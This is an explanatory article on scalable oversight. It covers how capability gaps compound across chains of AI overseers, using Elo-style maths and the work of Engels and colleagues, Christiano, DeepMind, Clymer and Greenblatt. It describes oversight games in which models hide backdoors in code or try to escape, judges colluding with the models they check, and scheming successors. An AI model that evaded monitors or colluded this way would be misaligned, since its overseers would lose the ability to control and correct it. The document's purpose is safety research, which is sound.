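# How small capability gaps compound across chains of AI overseers

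## Rating differences and chains of overseers

A chain of overseers is a proposed method for supervising AI systems too capable for any person to check directly. A person checks model 1, which is slightly more capable than the person. If model 1 passes, the person trusts it to check model 2, which is slightly more capable again. Model 2 then checks model 3, and so on up to a model whose work no human could follow. No overseer has to judge a model far more capable than itself. The question is whether a chain in which every gap is modest can still be unreliable from end to end.

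In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call the method nested scalable oversight (others call it bootstrapped supervision) and make a first attempt to quantify it. Earlier work on chains of overseers had mostly offered qualitative arguments. They followed the example of other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power, where US regulators want the chance of core damage at a reactor to be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

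An overseer is a person or model that checks another model's work. The model it checks, usually the stronger of the two, is the overseen model. Engels and colleagues call them the Guard and the Houdini. A step is one overseer checking one overseen model, and its capability gap is the difference in general ability between the two. A step succeeds when the overseer catches or corrects what it should. End-to-end success is the probability that every step in the chain succeeds.

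A step in the chain can take several forms. In debate, two models argue before a judge, the overseer, who decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears a single model argue for one answer, which may be wrong. In weak-to-strong training, developers train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, without a judge. Each of these arrangements suffers if the models have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, because a checker will miss mistakes that come from a blind spot it shares with the model it checks.

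### The Elo formula

To ask what a "modest" gap does to a step, one needs a unit for gaps. Chess has had one for decades. Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised a rating system in which the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. For a player rated *d* points below the opponent, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Engels and colleagues use the same formula for AI models. The 10 and the 400 are conventions inherited from chess. FIDE, the international chess federation, instead uses a printed table from its *Rating Regulations* (FIDE, 2023). In an older edition of the handbook, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* described the formula as a close approximation to the table, and the two agree closely at ordinary rating gaps.

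| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score | Odds against the weaker player | FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% | 1.8 to 1 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% | 3.2 to 1 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% | 10 to 1 | 8% |

The percentages fall irregularly, but every extra 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. A player's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of their chance of winning to their chance of losing. Under Elo's formula, the weaker player's log-odds (in base 10, ignoring draws) are −*d*/400, so a rating difference is log-odds in another unit. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) gives the standard illustration. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in each case, so A should beat C at odds of 16 to 1, or 94.1% of the time.

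That last inference assumes additivity, as Elo's system does, meaning that the log-odds between neighbouring players in a chain must sum to the log-odds between the first and last players. Additivity is stronger than transitivity, which requires only that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) traces additivity to the premise that a single number can represent all of a player's skill, which is not always true in real games.

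In chess, expected score also differs from the chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, analysed 7.7 million games played between January 2016 and April 2023. With White rated 2,500 and Black 2,300, White won 69.3% of games, Black won 13.4% and 17.3% were draws, so Black's expected score was about 22%. Draws become more common as players improve, rising from 22% of games at an average rating of 1,800 to 40% at 2,400. Every game in Engels and colleagues' study ends with a winner, so expected score equals the chance of winning. This suits oversight, because an overseer who half-notices a hidden flaw but approves the work has still failed.

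### Nine steps of 200 points

A chess beginner might be rated 1,000, while a world champion is rated roughly 2,800. That 1,800-point gap can be divided into nine steps of 200 points, with a player at each level. Each player would score 24% against the player one step above, or about one point in every four games.

Now seat the player at the bottom opposite the player at the top. Odds of 3.16 to 1, multiplied together nine times, come to about 31,600 to 1. The beginner's expected score is about 1 in 30,000. (FIDE publishes no ratings below 1,400, so the lowest rungs are only an illustration.)

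That last number is unreliable because it depends heavily on the choice of curve. Elo seems originally to have proposed a different curve, based on the normal distribution, and Labelle gives the version behind FIDE's table. The two curves are within about one percentage point of each other at any gap up to 400, so they fit neighbouring rungs of the ladder almost equally well. At a gap of 200, both give the weaker player a 24% chance. At a gap of 1,800, however, the normal curve gives the beginner about 1 chance in 7 billion, which is smaller than the other curve's figure by a factor of about 200,000. Labelle lays out the mathematical case for each curve but does not know which to use. FIDE's table lists the weaker player's chance as .00 for any gap above 735 points, and when FIDE updates the rating of a player below 2,650, it treats every gap over 400 as 400.

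A chain of overseers has an advantage here because it depends only on contests between neighbours, where the curves agree and people can gather results. But 24% is a poor success rate for a safety check, and a chain needs all nine steps to succeed (whether their chances simply multiply is in dispute). If overseeing were like playing chess against a slightly better player, the plan would probably fail at the first step.

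### What a point is worth in football and Go

What a 200-point gap means depends on the rating scale. FIFA, the world football federation, uses different scales for its two rankings. For men's teams, FIFA's *Revision of the FIFA / Coca-Cola World Ranking* sets the divisor at 600, compared with 400 in chess. A team 200 points behind then has an expected result of 32%, and it takes a gap of 600 points to produce odds of ten to one. A draw again counts as half. A penalty shoot-out gives the winners 0.75 and the losers 0.5, so the two results add up to more than one and can't be chances of winning.

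The women's ranking is closer to chess. According to FIFA's *Women's World Ranking Procedures*, a team with 72 more points than its opponents has a 60% chance of going through in a knock-out match on neutral ground, and a team with 100 more points has a 64% chance. Both figures fit a divisor of 400. Unlike in chess, though, the result used in the calculation depends on goals scored as well as who won.

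Even within one game, the rating scale can change. Milvang found in 2015 that chess results did not follow FIDE's published probabilities, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed the ratings between 1,000 and 2,000 so that they would match again. Two players in that range who had been 100 points apart were now 60 apart, though neither player's skill had changed.

Go ratings depart further from the simple formula. Amateur grades rise from 30 kyu, for beginners, to 1 kyu, and then continue upward from 1 dan. The European Go Federation (EGF) allots 100 rating points to each grade, with 1 dan at 2,100. In the federation's former system, which the European Go Database documents, the divisor shrank as ratings rose. A player rated 100 had a 37.8% chance of beating an opponent rated 100 points higher, while a player rated 2,700 had a 19.3% chance. According to the database, stronger players play more consistently,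 so the better of two strong players wins more often.

In its 2020 report, the EGF's *Rating System Commission* kept this feature and proposed a new formula to match the record of actual results more closely. The proposed parameters were provisional. The forum thread *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* records the later ones, and skillratings, an open-source library of rating formulas, implements them. Lorenz Trippel, who manages the federation's ratings, announced in April 2021 that the new calculation was in force, in an email that gennan, a contributor to the thread, reposted there. For a player rated *r* against an opponent rated *s*, it amounts to:

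expected score = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − *r*) / (3300 − *s*))^7)

The ratio of the two players' distances from a ceiling at 3,300 is what matters. A 100-point difference barely affects this ratio far below the ceiling but changes it a good deal near the ceiling.

| Scale | Weaker side's expected score, 100 points behind | 200 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Elo formula) | 36% | 24% |
| Football, women | 36% | 24% |
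| Football, men | 41% | 32% |
| Go, weaker player 30 kyu | 46% | 42% |
| Go, weaker player 1 dan | 35% | 22% |
| Go, weaker player 5 dan | 28% | 12% |

One Go grade equals about 29 chess rating points at 30 kyu, 106 at 1 dan and 162 at 5 dan. If AI models resemble Go players in this way, a chain of models spaced equally on some general scale of ability would have harder steps towards the top, so its designers would have to place the later models closer together. Calling a gap small is a claim about odds. From here on, rating points are Elo points with a divisor of 400 unless otherwise stated.

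### Handicaps, home advantage and the overseer's advantage

So far the weaker side has had no help, but a handicap can offset a rating gap. In Go, the weaker player may start with extra stones on the board. With *H* stones, the rating system raises that player's rating by 100 × (*H* − 0.5) for that game. The European Go Database gives the example of a player rated 1,850 who takes five stones against one rated 2,400. The stones are worth 450 points, which cuts the gap from 550 to 100. Under the current formula, this raises the weaker player's chance of winning from 3% to 32%, and a sixth stone would make the game even.

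Home advantage in football works the same way, except that it isn't given deliberately. FIFA found that home teams in women's internationals won 66% of the points, so its women's ranking adds 100 rating points to the home team before predicting a result. The ranking therefore treats a home team rated 100 points below its visitors as their equal. The men's formula has no such adjustment.

The same device gives a model of oversight. The rules of a step may favour the overseer, who might have more time, better tools, or a second model pointing out flaws in the first one's argument. The overseer's advantage is the number of rating points by which the rules favour the overseer when both sides have equal general ability. Write *a* for the advantage and *d* for the capability gap, and in the simplest version, where a point of general ability is worth one point in either role, the chance that the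 step succeeds is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

At a gap of 200 points, an overseer with no advantage succeeds 24% of the time. An advantage of 200 points raises this to 50%, and one of 400 raises it to 76%. To reach 99%, the overseer needs an advantage of 1,000 points, five times the gap. Success therefore depends on the overseer's advantage as well as the gap, and the gap may matter less when each step must be very reliable.

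The formula assumes a constant advantage at each step, but the same concession on the board can be worth a different number of rating points at different levels of play. In Milvang's data, having the white pieces was worth 19 rating points at an average rating of 1,800 and 36 at 2,400. Labelle's rough fitted curve puts the value of a pawn's head start at about 71 points for players rated 1,000 and 230 for players rated 2,200. In both cases, the stronger players gained more from the same concession. Overseers might too, which would help the upper part of a chain. But this evidence comes from board games, and someone would have to test whether the advantage stays constant from step to step in a chain of overseers.

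The model also uses two kinds of rating. A general rating measures a model's overall ability. Engels and colleagues took theirs from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of models' answers, and acknowledge that it is an imperfect measure. An oversight rating measures how well a model does in one role in one oversight game, so the same model has different ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. General and oversight ratings can rise at different rates. A hundred extra points of general ability might add fifty points to a model's skill at catching hidden flaws and two hundred to its skill at hiding them. The overseer's advantage would then shrink as both sides improve, even under the same rules.

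Each game defines a win differently. In the version of debate that Engels and colleagues used, the overseer wins by picking the correct side, which a judge who guesses will do half the time. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini must write a program that passes its original tests, gives a wrong output on an input the Houdini has chosen, and gets past the Guard's inspection. If the program fails at any of the three, the Guard wins, even if the Guard noticed nothing. In Mafia, a party game of hidden roles, five villagers act as Guards and try to vote out one secret killer. In Wargames, a third model narrates a story about an AI company, and the Guard wins if the narrator judges that the AI has not escaped after five rounds.

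None of these games requires the overseer to be the better player in general. A judge, for example, can pick the right side without being able to out-argue either debater. The researchers prompted every Houdini to try to win, so the success rates apply to overseers facing a model that is working against them. If the model is honest, there may be nothing to catch, and the overseer's job is then to approve good work.

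## The case that small steps keep every overseer in charge

The people most hopeful about chains of overseers mostly picture a process less adversarial than a chess match, in which the overseer has help, the model it checks is probably honest, and each model that passes makes a slightly better overseer than the one before. Two separate claims support this picture. The first is that a small capability gap makes checking easier, and the second is that errors shrink between steps because each overseer corrects some of the errors it inherits. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, and the main proponents rely on them to different degrees.

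### A team of copies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method for tasks that no person can demonstrate or judge alone. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Nobody can tell at a glance which is better, and waiting ten years to find out is too slow. But a person could split the question into smaller ones, such as what each design will cost, who it will serve badly, and how often it will break down. They could then give each question to a copy of an AI model and combine the answers.

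That team, one person and several copies of the model, becomes the model's teacher. Training then goes round in a loop:

1. The model starts out answering at random, so the person does all the useful work, and the model learns to copy the person's answers to easy questions.
2. The person breaks slightly harder questions into easy ones and hands those to copies of the model.
3. The model learns to give the team's answers by itself, in one go.
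4. Copies of the improved model join the team, which can now handle harder questions still.

At each point, the team that trains the model is "modestly smarter" than the model working alone, which reverses the usual capability gap. The team stays ahead because its members improve whenever the model does.

The argument depends on the assumption that several copies of an agent, coordinated by a person, do better than one. According to Christiano and colleagues, even if ten agents together perform only 10% better than one, they would still provide a useful training signal. The copies can also work one after another, so they may still suit tasks that are hard to divide among people working at the same time.

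The researchers tried the method on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must say where an item ends up after many shuffles. This question is easy to split up, because 20 shuffles are just ten shuffles followed by ten more. A hard-coded program took the person's place in splitting up the questions. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that program, while direct training took tens of millions of worked examples.

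So the loop can be stable, at least when someone already knows how to split up the problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can do this for messy real-world tasks.

Having a stronger overseer at every step made the training possible, but errors still accumulated as the questions got harder. A hard question needs several correct answers from the level below, so during training the team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was one level down. The model, which was imitating the team, was even less accurate.

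### Voting before each step

Christiano described this problem in 2016, along with a possible remedy, reliability amplification. Suppose a team's answer depends on ten copies of a model, each copy goes wrong 1% of the time, and one bad contribution is enough to spoil the answer. The team then goes wrong about 10% of the time. A second team of ten models, each as unreliable as the first team, would go wrong about 63% of the time.

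The remedy is to make the model more reliable before building anything bigger out of it. Take three copies. They discuss the question, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable. The proposal with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. If each copy fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, there are three cases:

| Copies that fail | How often | Outcome |
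|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | Good |
| One | 2.94% | Depends on whether the two sound copies can spot the bad proposal |
| Two or three | 0.03% | Bad |

The value of the vote depends on the middle row. If the sound copies can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the group in effect picks at random and still fails 1% of the time. If they always can, it fails only 0.03% of the time. A team of ten such groups then fails about 0.3% of the time, which is less often than the single copy at the start. Another round of voting and team-building lowers the rate to about 0.03%, so the system becomes more reliable as it becomes more capable.

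This works only if failures are rare to begin with. The same procedure raises a 5% failure rate to 7% after one round and 13% after two, even when sound copies always recognise a bad proposal. The break-even point in this example is about 3.5%.

The voters also have to be good enough. Suppose a bad copy gets its way in one case out of ten when the other two are sound. A vote then cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.32%, but a team of ten pushes it back up to 3.2%. A second layer of voting, among three groups of three, would cut the 0.32% to 0.1% and so just keep pace. But voting takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem, which makes the system less capable. Christiano's condition for making progress weighs these costs against each other:

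Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*

Here Δ′ is the capability gained by forming a team, and *R*′ is the factor by which the team multiplies failures. Δ is the capability lost by voting, and *R* is the factor by which a vote divides failures. In the example, *R*′ is 10 and *R* is about 3, so it takes about two votes to offset the increase in failures from one team. Forming a team must therefore add more than about twice the capability that a vote loses. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure would meet this condition.

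A harder requirement is that the copies fail on different inputs. A failure rate of 1% might mean that each copy has a 1% chance of failing on any question, in which case the others can outvote it. Or it might mean that every copy fails on the same 1% of questions, in which case all three make the same mistake and voting leaves the rate at 1%. Voting makes things worse on questions where most copies fail, raising a 60% failure rate to 65%. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem and hoped that other techniques could make them harder to find.

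Voting also requires copies of roughly equal ability, because a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could steer them towards a mistake too subtle for them to notice.

### A trusted model judges its successor

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies mainly on the claim that small gaps between overseer and model make checking easier. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which addresses systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap widens, especially when the model works at machine scale and speed. They don't plan to rely on human overseers alone, because they see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level.

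One of their answers is to give the overseer an assistant as capable as the model under review. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check an AI-written contract of several thousand pages. If a second AI points to a few lines that look wrong, a person can judge those lines quickly. In the rating model, this help raises the overseer's advantage without changing the capability gap.

Another answer is to choose an overseer closer in capability to the model. In what Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping, developers use the previous generation of a system to judge the new one during training. They must already have aligned the earlier model, meaning that it pursues the goals they intended. They can then expect it to try its best as a judge.

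Shah and colleagues don't think bootstrapping carries over easily to their second line of defence, which is meant to limit the damage if a model turns out to be misaligned after all. There the judge is itself under suspicion, and might collude with the new model by letting bad behaviour through. They suggest testing the judge with planted failures that it can't distinguish from real ones. Colluding is also hard, because the judge has to overlook the bad behaviour almost every time. Flagging even half the cases would probably expose the new model.

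Bootstrapping also depends on successive generations being close in ability. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort increase gradually. In support, they cite research that predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another study predicted a model's average score on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power. A 20-point margin of error is rather wide for a plan that depends on knowing how big the next step will be. The assumption also doesn't limit how quickly generations arrive. If AI takes over much of AI research, they could arrive very quickly and still be close in ability.

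The plan does not claim that errors shrink from one generation to the next. It leaves goal drift, a gradual change in what a system is trying to do, for future work.

Without such a claim, smaller steps have limited benefit. Under the rating formula, an overseer with a 200-point advantage succeeds 50% of the time at a gap of 200 points, 64% at a gap of 100, and 76% when there is no gap. Halving the gap also doubles the number of steps, so a reliable chain needs something else to lower the failure rate.

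### From three months of work to decades

In more ambitious plans, the trusted model does research as well as judging. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the general pattern. Copies of agent N and human researchers work out how to align agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy agent N+1, which then helps to assess agent N+2. Proponents hope that small gaps will keep the research needed at each stage within the current agent's abilities.

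In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer made a detailed case for a plan of this kind. Suppose an AI faithfully simulates a top human researcher doing three months of work. Its task is to create a simulation that stays faithful for six months. That simulation creates a twelve-month version, and so on. Eight doublings would turn three months into 64 years.

Going in stages means that each agent faces only a small change from the conditions in which its predecessor tested it. Nobody has to test an agent on three months of work and then trust it with decades of work. Clymer argues that if the change is small, an agent that behaved well in testing is unlikely to behave very differently afterwards, unless it was faking. So each agent has to build a more capable successor and make sure the successor's good behaviour is genuine.

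Clymer borrows from iterated amplification to illustrate how a three-month agent could produce a six-month one. Many copies of the three-month agent, working together, produce the sort of work that a six-month agent would. Ten copies could probably also check whether a supposed six-month agent was as competent as it looked. Clymer thinks developers are more likely to train agents on tasks with checkable answers and add some oversight at the end than to follow this process exactly, and that early agents would train their successors in much the same way.

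Each agent in the chain may be able to control its successor during short tasks, but it has to trust that successor to create the next agent. The people at the start cannot restrain the agents at the end, which would be capable of doing something other than what those people want. Clymer thinks the people could still trust these final agents, provided the early agents are honest. Clymer sees ensuring that honesty as the main problem left for humans, though critics doubt that humans could tell whether they had solved it.

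An agent's goals might shift a little, or its reasoning might falter in some area, and its successor might inherit the fault and add another. Clymer concedes that such errors might compound if no one were looking for them, but expects faithful agents to look. They could maintain a diverse population of agents that tend to fail in different ways, use lie detection and ordinary behavioural tests to find one another's faults, and fix them before moving on.

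Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. A small change pushes the ball up the side, and it rolls back as the agents find and repair whatever the change broke. A large enough change would push the ball over the rim, and it would not roll back.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the repairs. Suppose each step introduces new errors into 1% of a model's decisions, and some share of the existing errors survives:

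| Share of old errors surviving each step | Errors after 10 steps | Errors after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |
| 110% (old errors breed new ones) | 16% | Every decision |

If each step adds errors at a rate *s* and a share *r* of the old ones survives, the total levels off at *s* / (1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. Smaller steps should reduce *s*, but reducing *r* requires overseers to find and fix inherited errors. If they never do, and new errors are proportional to step size, taking twice as many steps of half the size leaves the total unchanged. The case for small steps therefore depends both on small gaps keeping errors correctable and on overseers correcting them.

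Clymer doesn't know whether real systems behave like the ball in the bowl. Finding out would take experiments on actual chains of models. The case for handing over is instead that agents at least as capable and trustworthy as human researchers could investigate the problem at least as well, so letting them take over would be no more dangerous than keeping humans in charge. This is much weaker than saying that the chain would be reliable, since both options might end badly.

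### The basin of good deference

Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026) considers handing nearly everything over to AIs, including building successor systems, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt hopes the first AIs put in charge will be in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning that they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs they create are even more so.

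This extends an older idea, the basin of corrigibility. A corrigible AI accepts correction from the people in charge of it, and a sufficiently corrigible one would help them make it more corrigible. Greenblatt thinks the AIs will also need good judgment. A well-meaning AI could still cause a catastrophe, for example by building much more capable successors before it knew how to align them.

Greenblatt would keep the first step small by handing over to AIs only a little above the minimum ability required. A reasonable target is the level of top human experts in safety research. Such AIs might do the equivalent of a year or two of work before building successors more capable by about one human standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth. AIs that can stay aligned through several years of work could then extend that period to decades. As in Clymer's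 plan, the start is the hard part, and Greenblatt guesses that most of the difficulty lies in getting AIs to match top experts safely for any reasonable period, such as a month.

Greenblatt uses the term "deference-goodness tax" for the work needed to keep new systems within the basin, relative to the work needed to make them more capable. The tax might be negligible, or it might be ten times the capabilities work. AIs racing against a less careful developer might be unable to do this extra work in time. In Clymer's analogy, the next nudge would come before the ball had rolled back. The AIs could try to gain time by coordinating with rivals or persuading governments to act.

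Greenblatt says it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to get into, and "whether this is real", but feels fairly confident that something like it is. The more plausible worry is that the basin exists but is very hard to reach.

Greenblatt gives the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside threats. The figure comes with a question mark and is a personal judgment, not the result of a calculation or experiment. It also depends heavily on the good start. The essay mostly assumes that the first AIs aren't scheming, but scheming is probably most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare. If developers had only an even chance of a good start, and a bad start meant failure, a 90% chance of success after a good start would become 45% overall.

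The estimate covers the whole succession of AIs, so it also limits how risky each step can be. If ten generations had equal and independent chances of success, each would need about a 99% chance for the whole succession to have a 90% chance. In a basin, the early generations could be riskier than that, because each success would make later generations safer.

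## The case that failure chances multiply along the chain

In the model that Engels and colleagues built, every step must succeed and the chances multiply, so a chain of ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, has only a 35% chance of succeeding. The model does not include Greenblatt's basin, where, if it exists, each success makes the next one likelier. Someone who agrees that small gaps make checking easier can still doubt the chain, because smaller gaps mean more checks.

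The rule comes from engineering, where it is now called Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser. A US Department of Defense handbook traces "probably the first reliability model" to the team behind Germany's V-1 missile in the Second World War. A machine that needs all its parts can be less reliable than its worst part. If it has two parts, one that works 95% of the time and one that works 80% of the time, the machine works 76% of the time.

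In the chess ladder, where the weaker player has a 24% chance of winning at each of the nine steps, the chance of winning all nine games is about 1 in 375,000. That is roughly a twelfth of the beginner's chance in a direct match with the champion. For a chain to help, the overseers need something that the weaker player in chess lacks.

### One formula for the chain

Let *D* be the total capability gap between the first overseer and the final model, *n* the number of equal steps, and *A* the overseer's advantage, which is the same at every step. Each step then has a gap of *D*/*n*. Putting that into the formula for a single step and multiplying *n* of them together gives:

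success = (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))^(−*n*)

Engels and colleagues write Δgeneral for *D*, and Δdomain for the final model's oversight rating as a Houdini minus the first overseer's as a Guard. If each point of general ability adds one point to the rating in either role, a Houdini as capable as the first overseer has a rating *D* points below the final model's. The first overseer's Guard rating then exceeds that Houdini's rating by Δgeneral − Δdomain, which is *A*.

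Three cases show how differently chains can behave:

| Steps | Gap 400, no advantage | Gap 400, advantage 400 | Gap 2,000, advantage 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 11 | 0.01% | 27.8% | 73.4% |
| 40 | Almost nil | 1.8% | 58.9% |

### When smaller steps make things worse

In the first case, the rules favour neither side, and every extra step lowers the chance of success. Suppose the odds against the overseer at each of two steps are *x* to 1. The two-step chain then succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *x*)², or 1/(1 + 2*x* + *x*²). Because rating differences add, the odds against a single jump over the same distance are *x*² to 1, so the jump succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *x*²). The chain is less likely to succeed because its denominator is larger by 2*x*, and longer chains add more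 terms of the same kind. An overseer with no advantage should therefore make the whole jump at once, though it will probably still lose.

With an advantage of 400 points, splitting the same gap in two pays for itself, but splitting it in three is slightly worse than splitting it in two. The formula gives an exact condition for two steps to beat one:

10^(−*A*/400) < 1 − 2 × 10^(−*D*/800)

For a total gap of 400 points, the overseer needs an advantage of more than 174. For a total gap below about 241 points, the right-hand side is negative and no advantage is large enough. A strong overseer would succeed more often by covering such a gap in one step, because the gap lowers its chance of success so little that the benefit of smaller steps is outweighed by the added chance to fail. If two steps are no better than one, longer chains won't be better either.

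At a total gap of 2,000 points, by contrast, an advantage of just over one point is enough to make two steps better than one. But both options then have only around a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so even the best number of steps can be almost certain to fail.

Adding steps without limit eventually makes a chain almost certain to fail. As the capability gap at each step shrinks towards zero, the chance of failure at that step falls only to a minimum set by the overseer's advantage. An overseer with an 800-point advantage still fails about 1% of the time against a model exactly as capable as itself. Past some point, each added step brings another chance of failure while barely reducing the chance at the other steps.

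### The best size of step

In the third case, one step almost never works and eleven work nearly three times out of four. A short derivation gives the best number when the overseer has a strong advantage at each step. The chance of failure at a step is then close to 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400), and the chain's total chance of failure is close to *n* times that. If *c* stands for *D* × ln 10 / 400, where ln 10 is about 2.303, then:

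failure ≈ *n* × e^(*c*/*n*) × 10^(−*A*/400)

More steps raise the first factor and lower the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives 1 − *c*/*n* = 0, so the best *n* is *c*, and the best size of step is:

*D*/*n* = 400 / ln 10 ≈ 174 points

The result doesn't depend on the total gap or the overseer's advantage. A gap of 174 points multiplies the odds of failure by e (about 2.7) compared with no gap. Smaller steps don't reduce those odds enough to make up for the extra steps they require.

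Engels and colleagues derived the same limit and compared it with a computer search over chains of up to 20 steps. At a total gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps and the search found nine.

Designers could miss this target by a wide margin without much harm. Steps of 200 points raise the total failure rate 1% above its minimum, and steps of 100 points raise it 14% above. Steps of 400 points raise it 60% above the minimum, and steps of 50 points raise it 70% above. These percentages apply only to strongly favoured overseers, but they mean that designers could space the models well without measuring general ability very precisely.

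Putting the best *n* back into the formula gives the lowest achievable rate of failure:

failure ≈ e × (*D* × ln 10 / 400) × 10^(−*A*/400)

Failure grows in proportion to the total gap, and every extra 400 points of advantage cut it tenfold. For a total gap of 2,000 points, the exact results are:

| Overseer's advantage | Success in one step | Best number of steps | Success of the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
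| 0 | 0.001% | 1 | 0.001% |
| 400 | 0.01% | 10 | 6.4% |
| 800 | 0.1% | 11 | 73.4% |
| 1,200 | 1% | 12 | 96.9% |
| 1,600 | 9.1% | 12 | 99.7% |

The approximation gives 31% failure at an advantage of 800, compared with the true 27%. It is too high because it counts a chain once for each step that fails. At larger advantages it is very accurate.

Chains look much better here than they did in the chess ladder. In a single jump, every 400 points of total gap multiply the odds against the overseer by ten. In a well-spaced chain with strong overseers, doubling the total gap only doubles the chance of failure, and 120 more points of advantage would cancel that increase. A long chain can therefore keep the risk of failure acceptable if the rules heavily favour the overseer at every step.

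One seemingly paradoxical result in the paper is that, for a fixed gap in oversight ratings, oversight gets easier as the final model becomes more capable in general. Suppose the final model is 300 points better at escaping than the first overseer is at guarding, so that a single step succeeds 15% of the time. If that model is 500 points ahead in general ability, the overseer has a 200-point advantage over a model of equal general ability, and the best chain, with two steps, succeeds 18% of the time. If it is 1,000 points ahead, that advantage is 700 points, and a chain of six steps succeeds 76% of the time. Engels and colleagues explain in their summary that a chain can exploit the larger gap in general ability. The final model is no better at escaping in the second case, so the models in between must be worse at it, and each trusted one makes a better Guard than the last.

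### When the advantage changes on the way up

So far a point of general ability has been worth one point in both roles. In practice the two roles can have different slopes, where a slope is the number of oversight points that each point of general ability adds. Let *u* be the overseer's slope and *v* the overseen model's. At a step whose overseer is *x* points more capable than the first overseer, the difference between the two sides' oversight ratings is:

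overseer's lead = *A* + (*u* − *v*)*x* − *v* × *D*/*n*

Here *A* is the advantage at the bottom of the chain. The middle term is how much that advantage has grown or shrunk since then, and the last term is how much the gap reduces the lead. A lead of zero means an even chance.

Take a total gap of 1,000 points, a starting advantage of 400, and an overseen model with a slope of 1. A single step succeeds 3% of the time whatever the overseer's slope is, because only the first overseer plays. The best chain depends heavily on that slope:

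| Overseer's slope | Advantage at the bottom and top | Best number of steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 400, rising to 900 | 7 | 55% |
| 1 | 400 throughout | 5 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 400, falling to −100 | 2 | 4% |

The designer should use more intermediate overseers when overseers improve faster than the models they check. If overseers improve more slowly, the later steps become the weak part of the chain.

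In an example from Engels and colleagues, the overseen model gains two oversight points for each one that the overseer gains. The total capability gap is 2,000 points. The overseer also starts with a 2,000-point advantage, but it has lost all of it by the top of the chain. The best chain has eleven steps. The early steps are almost certain to succeed, so a developer who tested only the first half of the chain would see an excellent safety record. The last three steps succeed 74%, 50% and 26% of the time, and the chance that all eleven succeed is only 8%.

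When the slopes are equal, one step is provably best if the overseer has no advantage. For unequal slopes, the paper relies on its numerical search, in which one step is always best once Δdomain exceeds *D* times the average of the two slopes. This means the average of the overseer's advantages at the bottom and top is negative. If the total gap in the last row of the table is doubled to 2,000 points, the advantage falls from 400 at the bottom to −600 at the top, an average of −100. One step is then the best plan, with 1 chance in 10,000 of success.

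In Backdoor Code, one of the four oversight games, Houdinis started behind but gained more from general ability, so two steps were best for mid-sized capability gaps and one step was best for larger ones.

Slopes don't continue for ever, either. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a given task to stay flat until a model is capable enough to attempt it, then rise, then flatten again once the model has nothing left to learn. Two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses would always draw. Where the curves are flat, the advice changes:

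- If the first overseer has already reached its upper limit, smarter overseers would do no better, so one step is best.
- If the final model is still too weak to attempt an escape properly, every weaker model is just as bad at it. Intermediate steps only add chances to fail, and one step is again best.
- If the final model has passed its upper limit, the chain needs to climb only to the point where that limit begins. The last overseer can then face the final model directly, however much more capable it is.

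The last of these could be very good news. If there is a limit to how well anything can hide a flaw in a piece of work, a finite chain could oversee a model of any ability. But nobody can tell from the rising part of a curve where it will flatten, and overseers might reach their limit first. When the researchers calculated the best chains for their four games, they assumed that neither side's curve would ever flatten.

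### What a high standard demands

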